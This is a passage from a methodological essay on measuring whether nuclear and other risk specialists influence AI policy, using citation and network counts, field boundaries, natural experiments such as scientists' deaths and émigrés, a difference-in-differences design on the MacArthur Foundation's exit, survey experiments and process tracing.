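The observed share was 16.9 per cent, about a third of the simple baseline, which assumes that everyone has the same number of co-authors. A better baseline keeps the network as it is and shuffles the labels among the people in it many times. Roytburg and Miller also did this, and their result was still far from what chance would produce.

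*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) applied the same technique to computer scientists. It found that members of the largest racial groups wrote together more than chance would predict. It didn't confirm earlier findings that men favour men as co-authors. Computer science may be different, or the earlier studies may not have controlled properly for the shape of the network.

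Signatures are weaker evidence of contact than joint papers. Angela Kane and Grimes both signed the 2023 statement on AI, but this doesn't suggest that they have ever spoken. The main error in analysing a signature network is to assume that people who signed the same list have a relationship. Hearings and small panels are better evidence of contact, but the organisers choose who attends, so an apparent link between fields may reflect one committee clerk's contacts. A researcher should calculate the scores with and without open letters, and check whether the people who seem to connect the fields mention each other's work in their testimony.

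### Where a field ends

All of these counts depend on who and what is considered part of a field. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date existential risk studies as a unified field to the early 2000s and place the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Pugwash in its prehistory. Dating the field to 1945 instead would make much of Pugwash's work on biological weapons work within one field, which would lower the count of spillovers.

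The nuclear field is just as hard to define. Hatz includes Cold War dynamics such as arms races, and searched for "CERN", the European particle physics laboratory, alongside "arms control". That is reasonable for a review of historical lessons, but a reference to CERN says little about the influence of weapons inspectors. The invented citation example shows how much such choices can matter:

| What counts | Nuclear references | All references | Expected share | Ratio |
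|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear policy works | 60 | 1,000 | 2% | 3.0 |
| The same, without AI papers about nuclear command | 25 | 800 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear policy and Cold War history | 80 | 1,000 | 5% | 1.6 |

Leaving out papers on nuclear command removes a subject that belongs to both fields. Adding Cold War history increases the number of references, but increases the number expected by chance even more.

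People in the middle cause the same trouble in a network. Roytburg and Miller give the share of ties within each community as 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. For every tie between the communities, this implies about 2.77 ties within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

This matches their overall figure exactly, so the figure appears to leave out ties to anyone whose papers matched both sets of keywords. The two specialist groups do keep largely to themselves, but the authors who matched both sets, and so belonged to neither group, made up 51 per cent of the network.

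No boundary is correct for every purpose, so the practical approach is to fix two or three before counting, publish the lists of journals, organisations and people each includes, and report every result under all of them. If a ratio stays well above 1 under each boundary, the choice of boundary doesn't matter much.

### Advice that leaves no record

A researcher who tried to measure Matthew Meselson's influence from public documents in 1970 would have found mainly the petition that President Johnson seems to have ignored, and would have missed the memo to Nixon on toxins.

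Public records can be misleading as well as incomplete. Someone with direct access to a minister has less need to organise a petition, so the most influential specialists may leave the fewest traces. Pugwash's confidentiality rule and the secrecy around nuclear weapons testing hide further evidence. British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, but the lists usually describe each meeting's purpose in a few words and don't include what anyone advised.

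Interviews can recover some of this. A researcher could promise anonymity to officials who worked on an AI decision and, before mentioning nuclear specialists, ask whose advice they sought. Officials forget, and they may prefer to credit a famous expert rather than a lobbyist, so the researcher should separately interview two people who attended the same meetings. Archives are better, but governments often keep such papers closed for decades.

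### What to publish each year

A small research group could keep track of the nuclear, biological and AI fields with five indicators:

| Indicator | What to publish with it |
|---|---|
| Cross-field ratio for each pair of fields, in both directions | The same ratio for aviation safety, and the result without the most influential paper |
| Share of 200 randomly chosen cross-field citations that borrow a specific method or finding | How often two readers agreed |
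| Moves between fields per 100 staff on a fixed list | The number of people untraced, and the previous fields of new AI policy staff |
| Links between fields at hearings and small panels, divided by the number expected from shuffled labels | The share of shortest chains that pass through the five people with the highest bridge scores |
| Share of interviewed officials who received advice from another risk field | The number approached and the number who replied |

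The citation work could start from the bibliography of CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, which is free to download and has had monthly updates since June 2019. The project's software could also reduce the amount of reading. In a 2018 test, its most inclusive setting found about 96 per cent of the relevant publications, though only a quarter of what it selected was relevant. The group would still have to add nuclear works that never mention existential risk, as well as important reports and forum posts that academic databases miss.

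Career and network figures would be small in any single year. If the nuclear organisations in the invented table lost 20 people to AI over five years, that would average four a year, and a rise from four to seven could easily be chance. The group should publish the raw numbers and three-year averages. It should also keep its methods fixed, or recalculate earlier years whenever it changes them.

Funders should be careful about rewarding organisations for high scores. An AI researcher can add three nuclear references to a paper with no effort, and a conference organiser can invite a retired admiral with very little. Both would raise the scores without anyone learning anything. The hand-read citations and the interviews are harder to manipulate, so they deserve a share of the budget even though they are the slowest to collect.

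## Showing that one field caused a change in another

AI policy papers might cite nuclear works three times as often as chance would predict even if nuclear specialists had never changed anyone's mind. Counting links between the fields more carefully can't show what AI policy would have looked like without the specialists.

### Three ways to be misled

A news event can make two fields change together, as can shared funders and shared worries. The film *Oppenheimer* opened in most of the world in July 2023. Suppose that newspapers then went from 100 to 150 articles a month about nuclear weapons, and from 20 to 30 comparing AI with the bomb. The film would have caused both increases, but they could be mistaken for evidence that nuclear experts had influenced the AI debate. To check this, one could look at Japan, where the film didn't open until March 2024. If Japanese newspapers didn't start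 making more of these comparisons until then, the film would be the more likely cause.

People who change fields also differ from those who stay. Suppose that former nuclear analysts now write six reports a year at AI institutes, while their old colleagues write four. If the movers were already writing five and a half before they left, the move can explain at most half a report a year. Real differences before a move can be larger. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after the collapse with those who stayed. Between 1978 and 1991, the movers had published an average of 17.8 papers each, and those who stayed had published 8.1.

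The third difficulty is subtler. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called it the reflection problem: a researcher who sees that members of a group behave alike can't easily tell whether the group's average behaviour influences each member. The average is made up of the members' own behaviour, much as a mirror image moves with the person in front of it. Suppose that everyone in an office of nuclear and AI analysts rates an AI treaty at 6 out of 10, and that support works like this:

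own support = personal leaning + c × average support in the office

If everyone has the same leaning, the average will be:

average support = personal leaning / (1 − c)

An average of 6 can result from a leaning of 6 with no influence between colleagues (c = 0) or from a leaning of 3 with strong influence (c = 0.5), so a survey of the office on a single day could not show which produced it.

An outside event could show whether colleagues influence each other. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the analysts take a course that raises their personal leaning by 2 points. If colleagues don't influence each other, the other half will stay at 6. If c is 0.5, the office average will rise to 8 and those who didn't take the course will move to 7. Manski adds that the researcher has to know who belongs to the group. An AI analyst, for example, may pay more attention to an online forum than to the arms-control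 expert at the next desk.

Economists who study science have found outside events of this kind in deaths and expulsions.

### When a leading scientist dies

A sudden death removes a scientist for reasons unrelated to how the subject was developing. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied leading American life scientists who died between 1979 and 2003. Of the 248 who had still been active, they kept the 112 whose colleagues could not have seen the death coming. This gave them 5,267 pairs of a dead scientist and a surviving co-author. They matched each survivor with a similar co-author of a leading scientist who was still alive. After the death, the survivors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover.

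Survivors who worked on topics close to the star's lost more than those who didn't. How often or how recently they had worked with the star made little difference, as did the star's connections to the main funding agency. The survivors seem to have lost a source of ideas rather than a patron.

This result is hard to reconcile with the history of Pugwash and Meselson, in which access and reputation carried over between fields more easily than technical knowledge did. Both findings may be right, since a minister may need only a reason to take a meeting, while a biologist needs ideas to use in research. For an AI institute, the result suggests that a former inspector will mostly affect colleagues who work on inspection, even if the rest of the office is friendly.

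In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) later studied how the deaths of 452 star scientists affected their whole subfields. They used software to group papers into narrow subfields by topic, then compared each dead star's subfields with similar ones whose star had lived. The two sets had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes it more credible that the deaths caused the later difference.

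Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had produced about 11 per cent of the papers, so the overall change should have been roughly:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ 5.4%

That is close to the direct estimate of 5.2 per cent, which was too imprecise to rule out no change. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but rarely built on the star's papers, and their work was disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous person, rather than because the stars kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

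A famous nuclear expert who dominates discussion of AI inspections could have the same two effects, helping close colleagues while discouraging a chip engineer with a better method. A researcher who interviewed only the colleagues would hear about the help and could miss the discouragement. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results even to other sciences that are structured differently, and policy research is less like biology than physics is.

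Deaths are also limited as evidence about people who change fields, because they show how much colleagues lose when an expert leaves, which may differ from how much a new field gains when one joins.

### When scientists arrive

On 7 April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), Moser, Voena and Waldinger traced 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. Ninety-three lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

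They then sorted American patents from 1920 to 1970 into 166 technical classes. Sixty classes included a patent by one of the émigrés, and the other 106 included patents by other German chemists but none by an émigré. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' classes relative to the rest.

The émigrés might have picked subjects that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the classes in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. The Nazis had dismissed these chemists mainly for their ancestry, not for their subjects' prospects in America. The estimate rose to 71 per cent, which suggests that the émigrés had ended up in less promising subjects, perhaps because antisemitic employers shut them out of better ones. The effect shrank most when the calculation allowed for each class's earlier trend, so some of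 the growth may already have been under way.

The growth came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. American inventors already working in these classes didn't become more productive. People who had shared a patent with an émigré became particularly active after 1940 and remained so through the 1950s. If nuclear specialists affect AI policy in the same way, a study that follows existing AI researchers for two years will miss most of the effect. Researchers would do better to identify the newcomers the specialists attracted over a longer period.

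The study leaves out émigré physicists such as Leo Szilard because much of their work was secret and they rarely patented it. A study of weapons scientists at AI companies would have the same problem.

The Soviet mathematicians had a less welcome effect. Borjas and Doran counted 1,051 who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Soviet mathematicians had specialised in different subjects from Americans, with far more work on differential equations and very little on statistics. Some Americans therefore faced many new rivals and potential collaborators, while others faced hardly any. The researchers measured each American's overlap with Soviet mathematics as a correlation. They found that someone with complete overlap published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992, relative to someone with none:

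0.13 × 17 years ≈ 2.2 papers

The average American published 6.8 papers in those 17 years, so the loss is about a third. But complete overlap is an extreme case. Among the ten Americans who had published most, the highest overlap was 0.63, and someone with an overlap of 0.3 would lose about 0.7 papers.

The most likely reason is that universities had limited jobs and journals had limited pages. In 1991–92, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 per cent of newly hired mathematics faculty. Some Americans moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing, and others changed subject. *Cognitive Mobility*, a second article by Borjas and Doran, found that Americans moved away from the fields that received many émigrés. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the Americans' lost output, so American mathematics as a whole didn't grow much.

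Knowledge did cross over, though. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers about tripled. Citations to Soviet papers from before the collapse rose 40 per cent above their earlier trend, although American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, helped him with it. Aird's reviewer suspected that printed knowledge spreads poorly unless the people who have it move too, and this is good evidence for that. It isn't conclusive, because letters, phone calls and short visits became easier at the same time as emigration.

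Crowding is probably less of a problem in AI policy, which has been adding jobs, than it was in mathematics in 1992. But some opportunities in AI policy are scarce, such as testifying before a parliamentary committee. If a committee hears four witnesses and one is a retired arms negotiator, that person takes a place someone else could have had.

### A study of MacArthur's exit

Because the MacArthur Foundation's exit hurt some nuclear organisations more than others, it could show whether losing grants pushes people into other risk fields.

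A researcher would begin by measuring each organisation's dependence, meaning the share of its income that came from MacArthur between 2016 and 2020. Using years before the announcement ensures that nothing an organisation did in response can affect the measure. The donors' database that Toma used to identify groups with few other major funders would supply the grants, and tax filings would supply total income. The researcher would then list everyone who worked at these organisations in January 2016 and find out who had moved to AI or biosecurity by January 2021. A second list would follow the staff of January 2021 until January 2026. The equation is:

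Y = organisation effect + year effect + b × (dependence × after) + error

Y is the percentage of an organisation's staff who moved into AI or biosecurity. The organisation effect controls for lasting differences between organisations, such as a Washington think tank always losing more people than a rural campaign group. The year effect, which here covers a five-year period, controls for changes that affected all organisations equally. "After" is 0 in the earlier period and 1 in the later one, so b measures the extra change at organisations that had relied on MacArthur. Borjas and Doran used an equation of the same form, with mathematicians in place of organisations and overlap with Soviet research in place of dependence on MacArthur.

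With invented numbers, and dependence simplified to yes or no, the result might look like this:

| Organisations | Moved, 2016–2021 | Moved, 2021–2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on MacArthur | 2% | 9% | 7 points |
| Others | 2% | 6% | 4 points |

b = (9 − 2) − (6 − 2) = 3 percentage points

The difference-in-differences estimate is 3 points, the 7-point rise among the dependent organisations minus the 4-point rise among the others. The rise among the others suggests that 4 of the 7 points would have happened anyway, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount if MacArthur had stayed. Looking only at the dependent organisations would attribute all 7 points to MacArthur's departure. If the dependent organisations had received an average of 40 per cent of their income from MacArthur and the others 10 per cent, the full equation would give b = 3 / (0.4 − 0.1)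 = 10 points, which is the predicted effect on an organisation that relied on MacArthur for all its income.

The nuclear field may be too small for a firm answer. With 400 staff in each group in each period, the uncertainty in the 3-point estimate would be:

standard error = √((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 400) ≈ 2.1 points

The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 7 points. The real range would be wider, because colleagues often leave together when their employer is in trouble.

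Any effect is also harder to see because every nuclear organisation could expect MacArthur's exit, whereas Azoulay and colleagues excluded deaths that co-workers could have expected. Organisations had almost three years to look for other money, and MacArthur gave final grants to some of the most dependent ones during that time. Most of the ten anchor organisations told the foundation's evaluators that they were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident. The foundation's staff also concluded that they should have planned the ending from the start and communicated it clearly, so organisations may have begun preparing at different times.

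Later funding makes the effects of MacArthur's exit harder to isolate. The Carnegie-led consortium can offer matching funds for projects its members choose, according to Open Nuclear Network, and this money may have reached organisations that the exit had hurt. That would make the exit look less damaging than it was. MacArthur has since turned to AI, and its website listed "AI Opportunity" among its main programmes by August 2026, when the foundation published *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*. If former nuclear grantees used their old contacts at MacArthur to get money for AI work, some moves into AI would reflect the foundation's new interest rather than the loss of its nuclear grants.

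### Separating the exit from the AI boom

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, midway through the later period, and demand for people who could work on AI policy grew quickly. The year effect controls for this growth only if the new jobs attracted staff at both groups of organisations equally.

Suppose that it didn't. Imagine that the boom raised the share moving to AI or biosecurity by 11 points among staff with technical training, and by 1 point among everyone else. If 60 per cent of staff at the dependent organisations had technical training, compared with 30 per cent elsewhere, the increases would be:

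dependent organisations: 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7 points

others: 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 1 = 4 points

These are exactly the increases in the invented table, so the boom could produce the whole 3-point estimate even if MacArthur's exit had no effect. In this case, the researcher can correct the estimate by comparing technical staff at dependent organisations with technical staff at other organisations, and doing the same for the remaining staff. The researcher would find no difference in either comparison.

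Other differences between the organisations may be harder to measure, so the study needs further tests. One is to compare the rates at which staff in each group moved to AI in every year from 2016 to 2020. If the rate was already growing faster at dependent organisations, the exit can't be the whole explanation.

Departures to jobs outside AI provide another test. An analyst whose grant has run out may go to a bank, a university or an embassy, whereas the AI boom should mainly increase moves into AI. If dependent organisations lost more people to AI but no more to other destinations, the boom would be the more likely cause, but if they lost more people both to AI and to other destinations, the loss of grants would be more likely.

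The timing of moves also helps separate the effect of lost funding from that of the AI boom. Nuclear analysts who moved to other risk fields between February 2021 and November 2022 did so after MacArthur's announcement but before ChatGPT's release. There may be few of them, since the foundation was still paying out grants. Toma mentions that MacArthur was not the first nuclear funder to leave, and earlier funders' departures could be more informative. If analysts also moved to other risk fields when a foundation left a decade or more ago, the AI boom can't have caused those moves.

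Even a convincing estimate would measure only departures from the nuclear field. Three extra percentage points among 400 staff would be 12 more departures. If each of those 12 people took a job that an equally good cybersecurity specialist would otherwise have had, the nuclear field would lose 12 people and AI policy would gain nothing. The experience of the American mathematicians is a reason not to assume that an influx of talent adds to the total.

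Measuring the benefit of hiring from the nuclear field requires information about the person who wasn't hired. AI institutes keep shortlists, so a researcher could compare posts that a nuclear candidate narrowly won with posts that one narrowly lost. Two years after hiring, reviewers who didn't know the employees' backgrounds could judge their work. This design at least addresses what the AI field gained, but few institutes would share their interview scores, and even fewer would have enough close decisions.

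### An experiment on the endorser's field

Endorsements are easier to study than careers because a researcher can randomly assign which endorser's name each participant sees. This deals with both shared causes and self-selection, because only chance determines which version a participant reads.

Every participant would read the same short proposal to let international inspectors visit the largest AI data centres. One group would see no endorser. The other groups would all see the same sentence of support from an invented person with the same name, age and seniority, but each group would be told a different profession: AI researcher, nuclear arms inspector, virologist or aviation-safety investigator. The most useful comparison is between the nuclear inspector and the aviation investigator. If both raise support equally, participants are responding to seniority or to inspection experience in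 general, not to the nuclear field in particular.

Participants would rate the proposal from 0 to 100 and could send a message about it to their elected representative. They would also rate how far they trust nuclear specialists on nuclear weapons, because an endorsement might increase support for an AI proposal but make the endorser's own field less credible. At the end, the researchers would tell participants that the endorser was invented.

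The effect is probably small, so the groups have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual significance level, the experiment needs:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance, and the 2 accounts for sampling error in both groups being compared. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. Five groups would require about 7,850 people. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many.

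A more ambitious version would test whether people trust experts only on subjects the experts can judge. Half the participants would read a claim that inspectors could detect cheating, which a nuclear inspector can judge fairly well. The other half would read a claim about the chance that AI causes human extinction, which the inspector can't judge. If the inspector's name raised belief in both claims equally, participants would be extending trust to a subject where it isn't justified. This test compares two differences, so its sampling error variance is twice that of a single difference. Detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 3,140 people in each of four groups, or 12,560 in all.

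The researchers should also ask participants again a month later, since Hovland and Weiss found that a source's influence can fade within weeks. If 30 per cent failed to return, each group in the simpler version would have to start with about 2,240 people to finish with 1,570.

A survey of the public would still provide little evidence about officials. A researcher might persuade 300 parliamentary staff to take part, but with 150 in each of two groups, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 standard deviations or larger. An invented inspector also lacks the fame of someone like Mike Mullen, so the result would apply to a job title, not to a well-known person.

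### Tracing a single decision

Political scientists use process tracing to investigate whether a particular nuclear specialist changed a particular AI rule, which averages across many cases can't show. They reconstruct the decision step by step and check whether the evidence matches what each explanation predicts.

Imagine that a ministry drafts a rule requiring a month's notice before inspectors visit an AI data centre. A retired inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency then advises the ministry, and the final rule requires only 24 hours' notice. Several kinds of document would help to establish whether the inspector's advice caused the change:

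| Document | Evidence for the inspector's influence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | The 24-hour clause first appears just after the inspector's visit | An earlier draft already contains it |
| The inspector's memo | It proposes 24 hours and gives a reason that officials later repeat | It doesn't discuss notice periods |
| Other people's submissions | Nobody else asked for short notice | A security agency had asked for 24 hours months before |
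| Officials' emails | They give the memo as the reason for the change | They say the ministry copied another country's law |

If an earlier draft already had the clause, the inspector can't have introduced it, though the inspector's advice may have helped it survive. Finding that the advice came before the clause is weaker evidence, because many other people were probably advising the ministry in the same month. Political scientists call this kind of check a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain possible but can pass and still be false.

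An email naming the memo as the reason would be a smoking gun, which is strong evidence when it turns up and weak evidence when it doesn't. Suppose that the researcher starts with a 25 per cent belief that the inspector changed the rule (odds of 1 to 3). Such an email might survive in 30 per cent of cases where the inspector had changed the rule, and in only 1 per cent of cases where the inspector hadn't:

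odds if the email turns up = (1 / 3) × (0.30 / 0.01) = 10

odds if it doesn't = (1 / 3) × (0.70 / 0.99) ≈ 0.24

Finding the email would raise the researcher's belief that the specialist had an influence to about 91 per cent, while not finding it would lower that belief only to about 19 per cent. A fruitless search of the files therefore does not justify concluding that the specialist had no influence.

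Toma observes that few politicians would readily admit that lobbying changed their minds about a nuclear treaty, and that it is hard to get policymakers to say on the record what shaped a vote. American regulators leave a better record than most. They usually publish a proposed rule, the comments they receive and a final rule with replies to the important comments. A researcher can compare the proposed and final rules to see which changes a nuclear specialist asked for, who else asked for them and what reason the agency gave. White House decisions and voluntary agreements with companies don't have to go through this process.

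Nixon's decision to ban toxins shows that good evidence for one explanation can fail to rule out another, since both Meselson and the State Department had wanted the ban. A dated note in Nixon's handwriting on Meselson's memo would be better evidence of Meselson's influence than his own recollections.

A change counts as a spillover only if it also draws on the nuclear field's work. In the imagined case, the memo might draw on visits to suspected nuclear sites to explain how much evidence a site's operators could remove in a month. The researcher should then check whether the ministry had also consulted people who inspect banks or food factories, who know about surprise visits too and might have given the same advice.

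Choosing cases because an AI rule looks like a nuclear one would make influence seem more common than it is. A better method is to pick about ten AI decisions before opening any files, including some where the government ignored advice from nuclear specialists.
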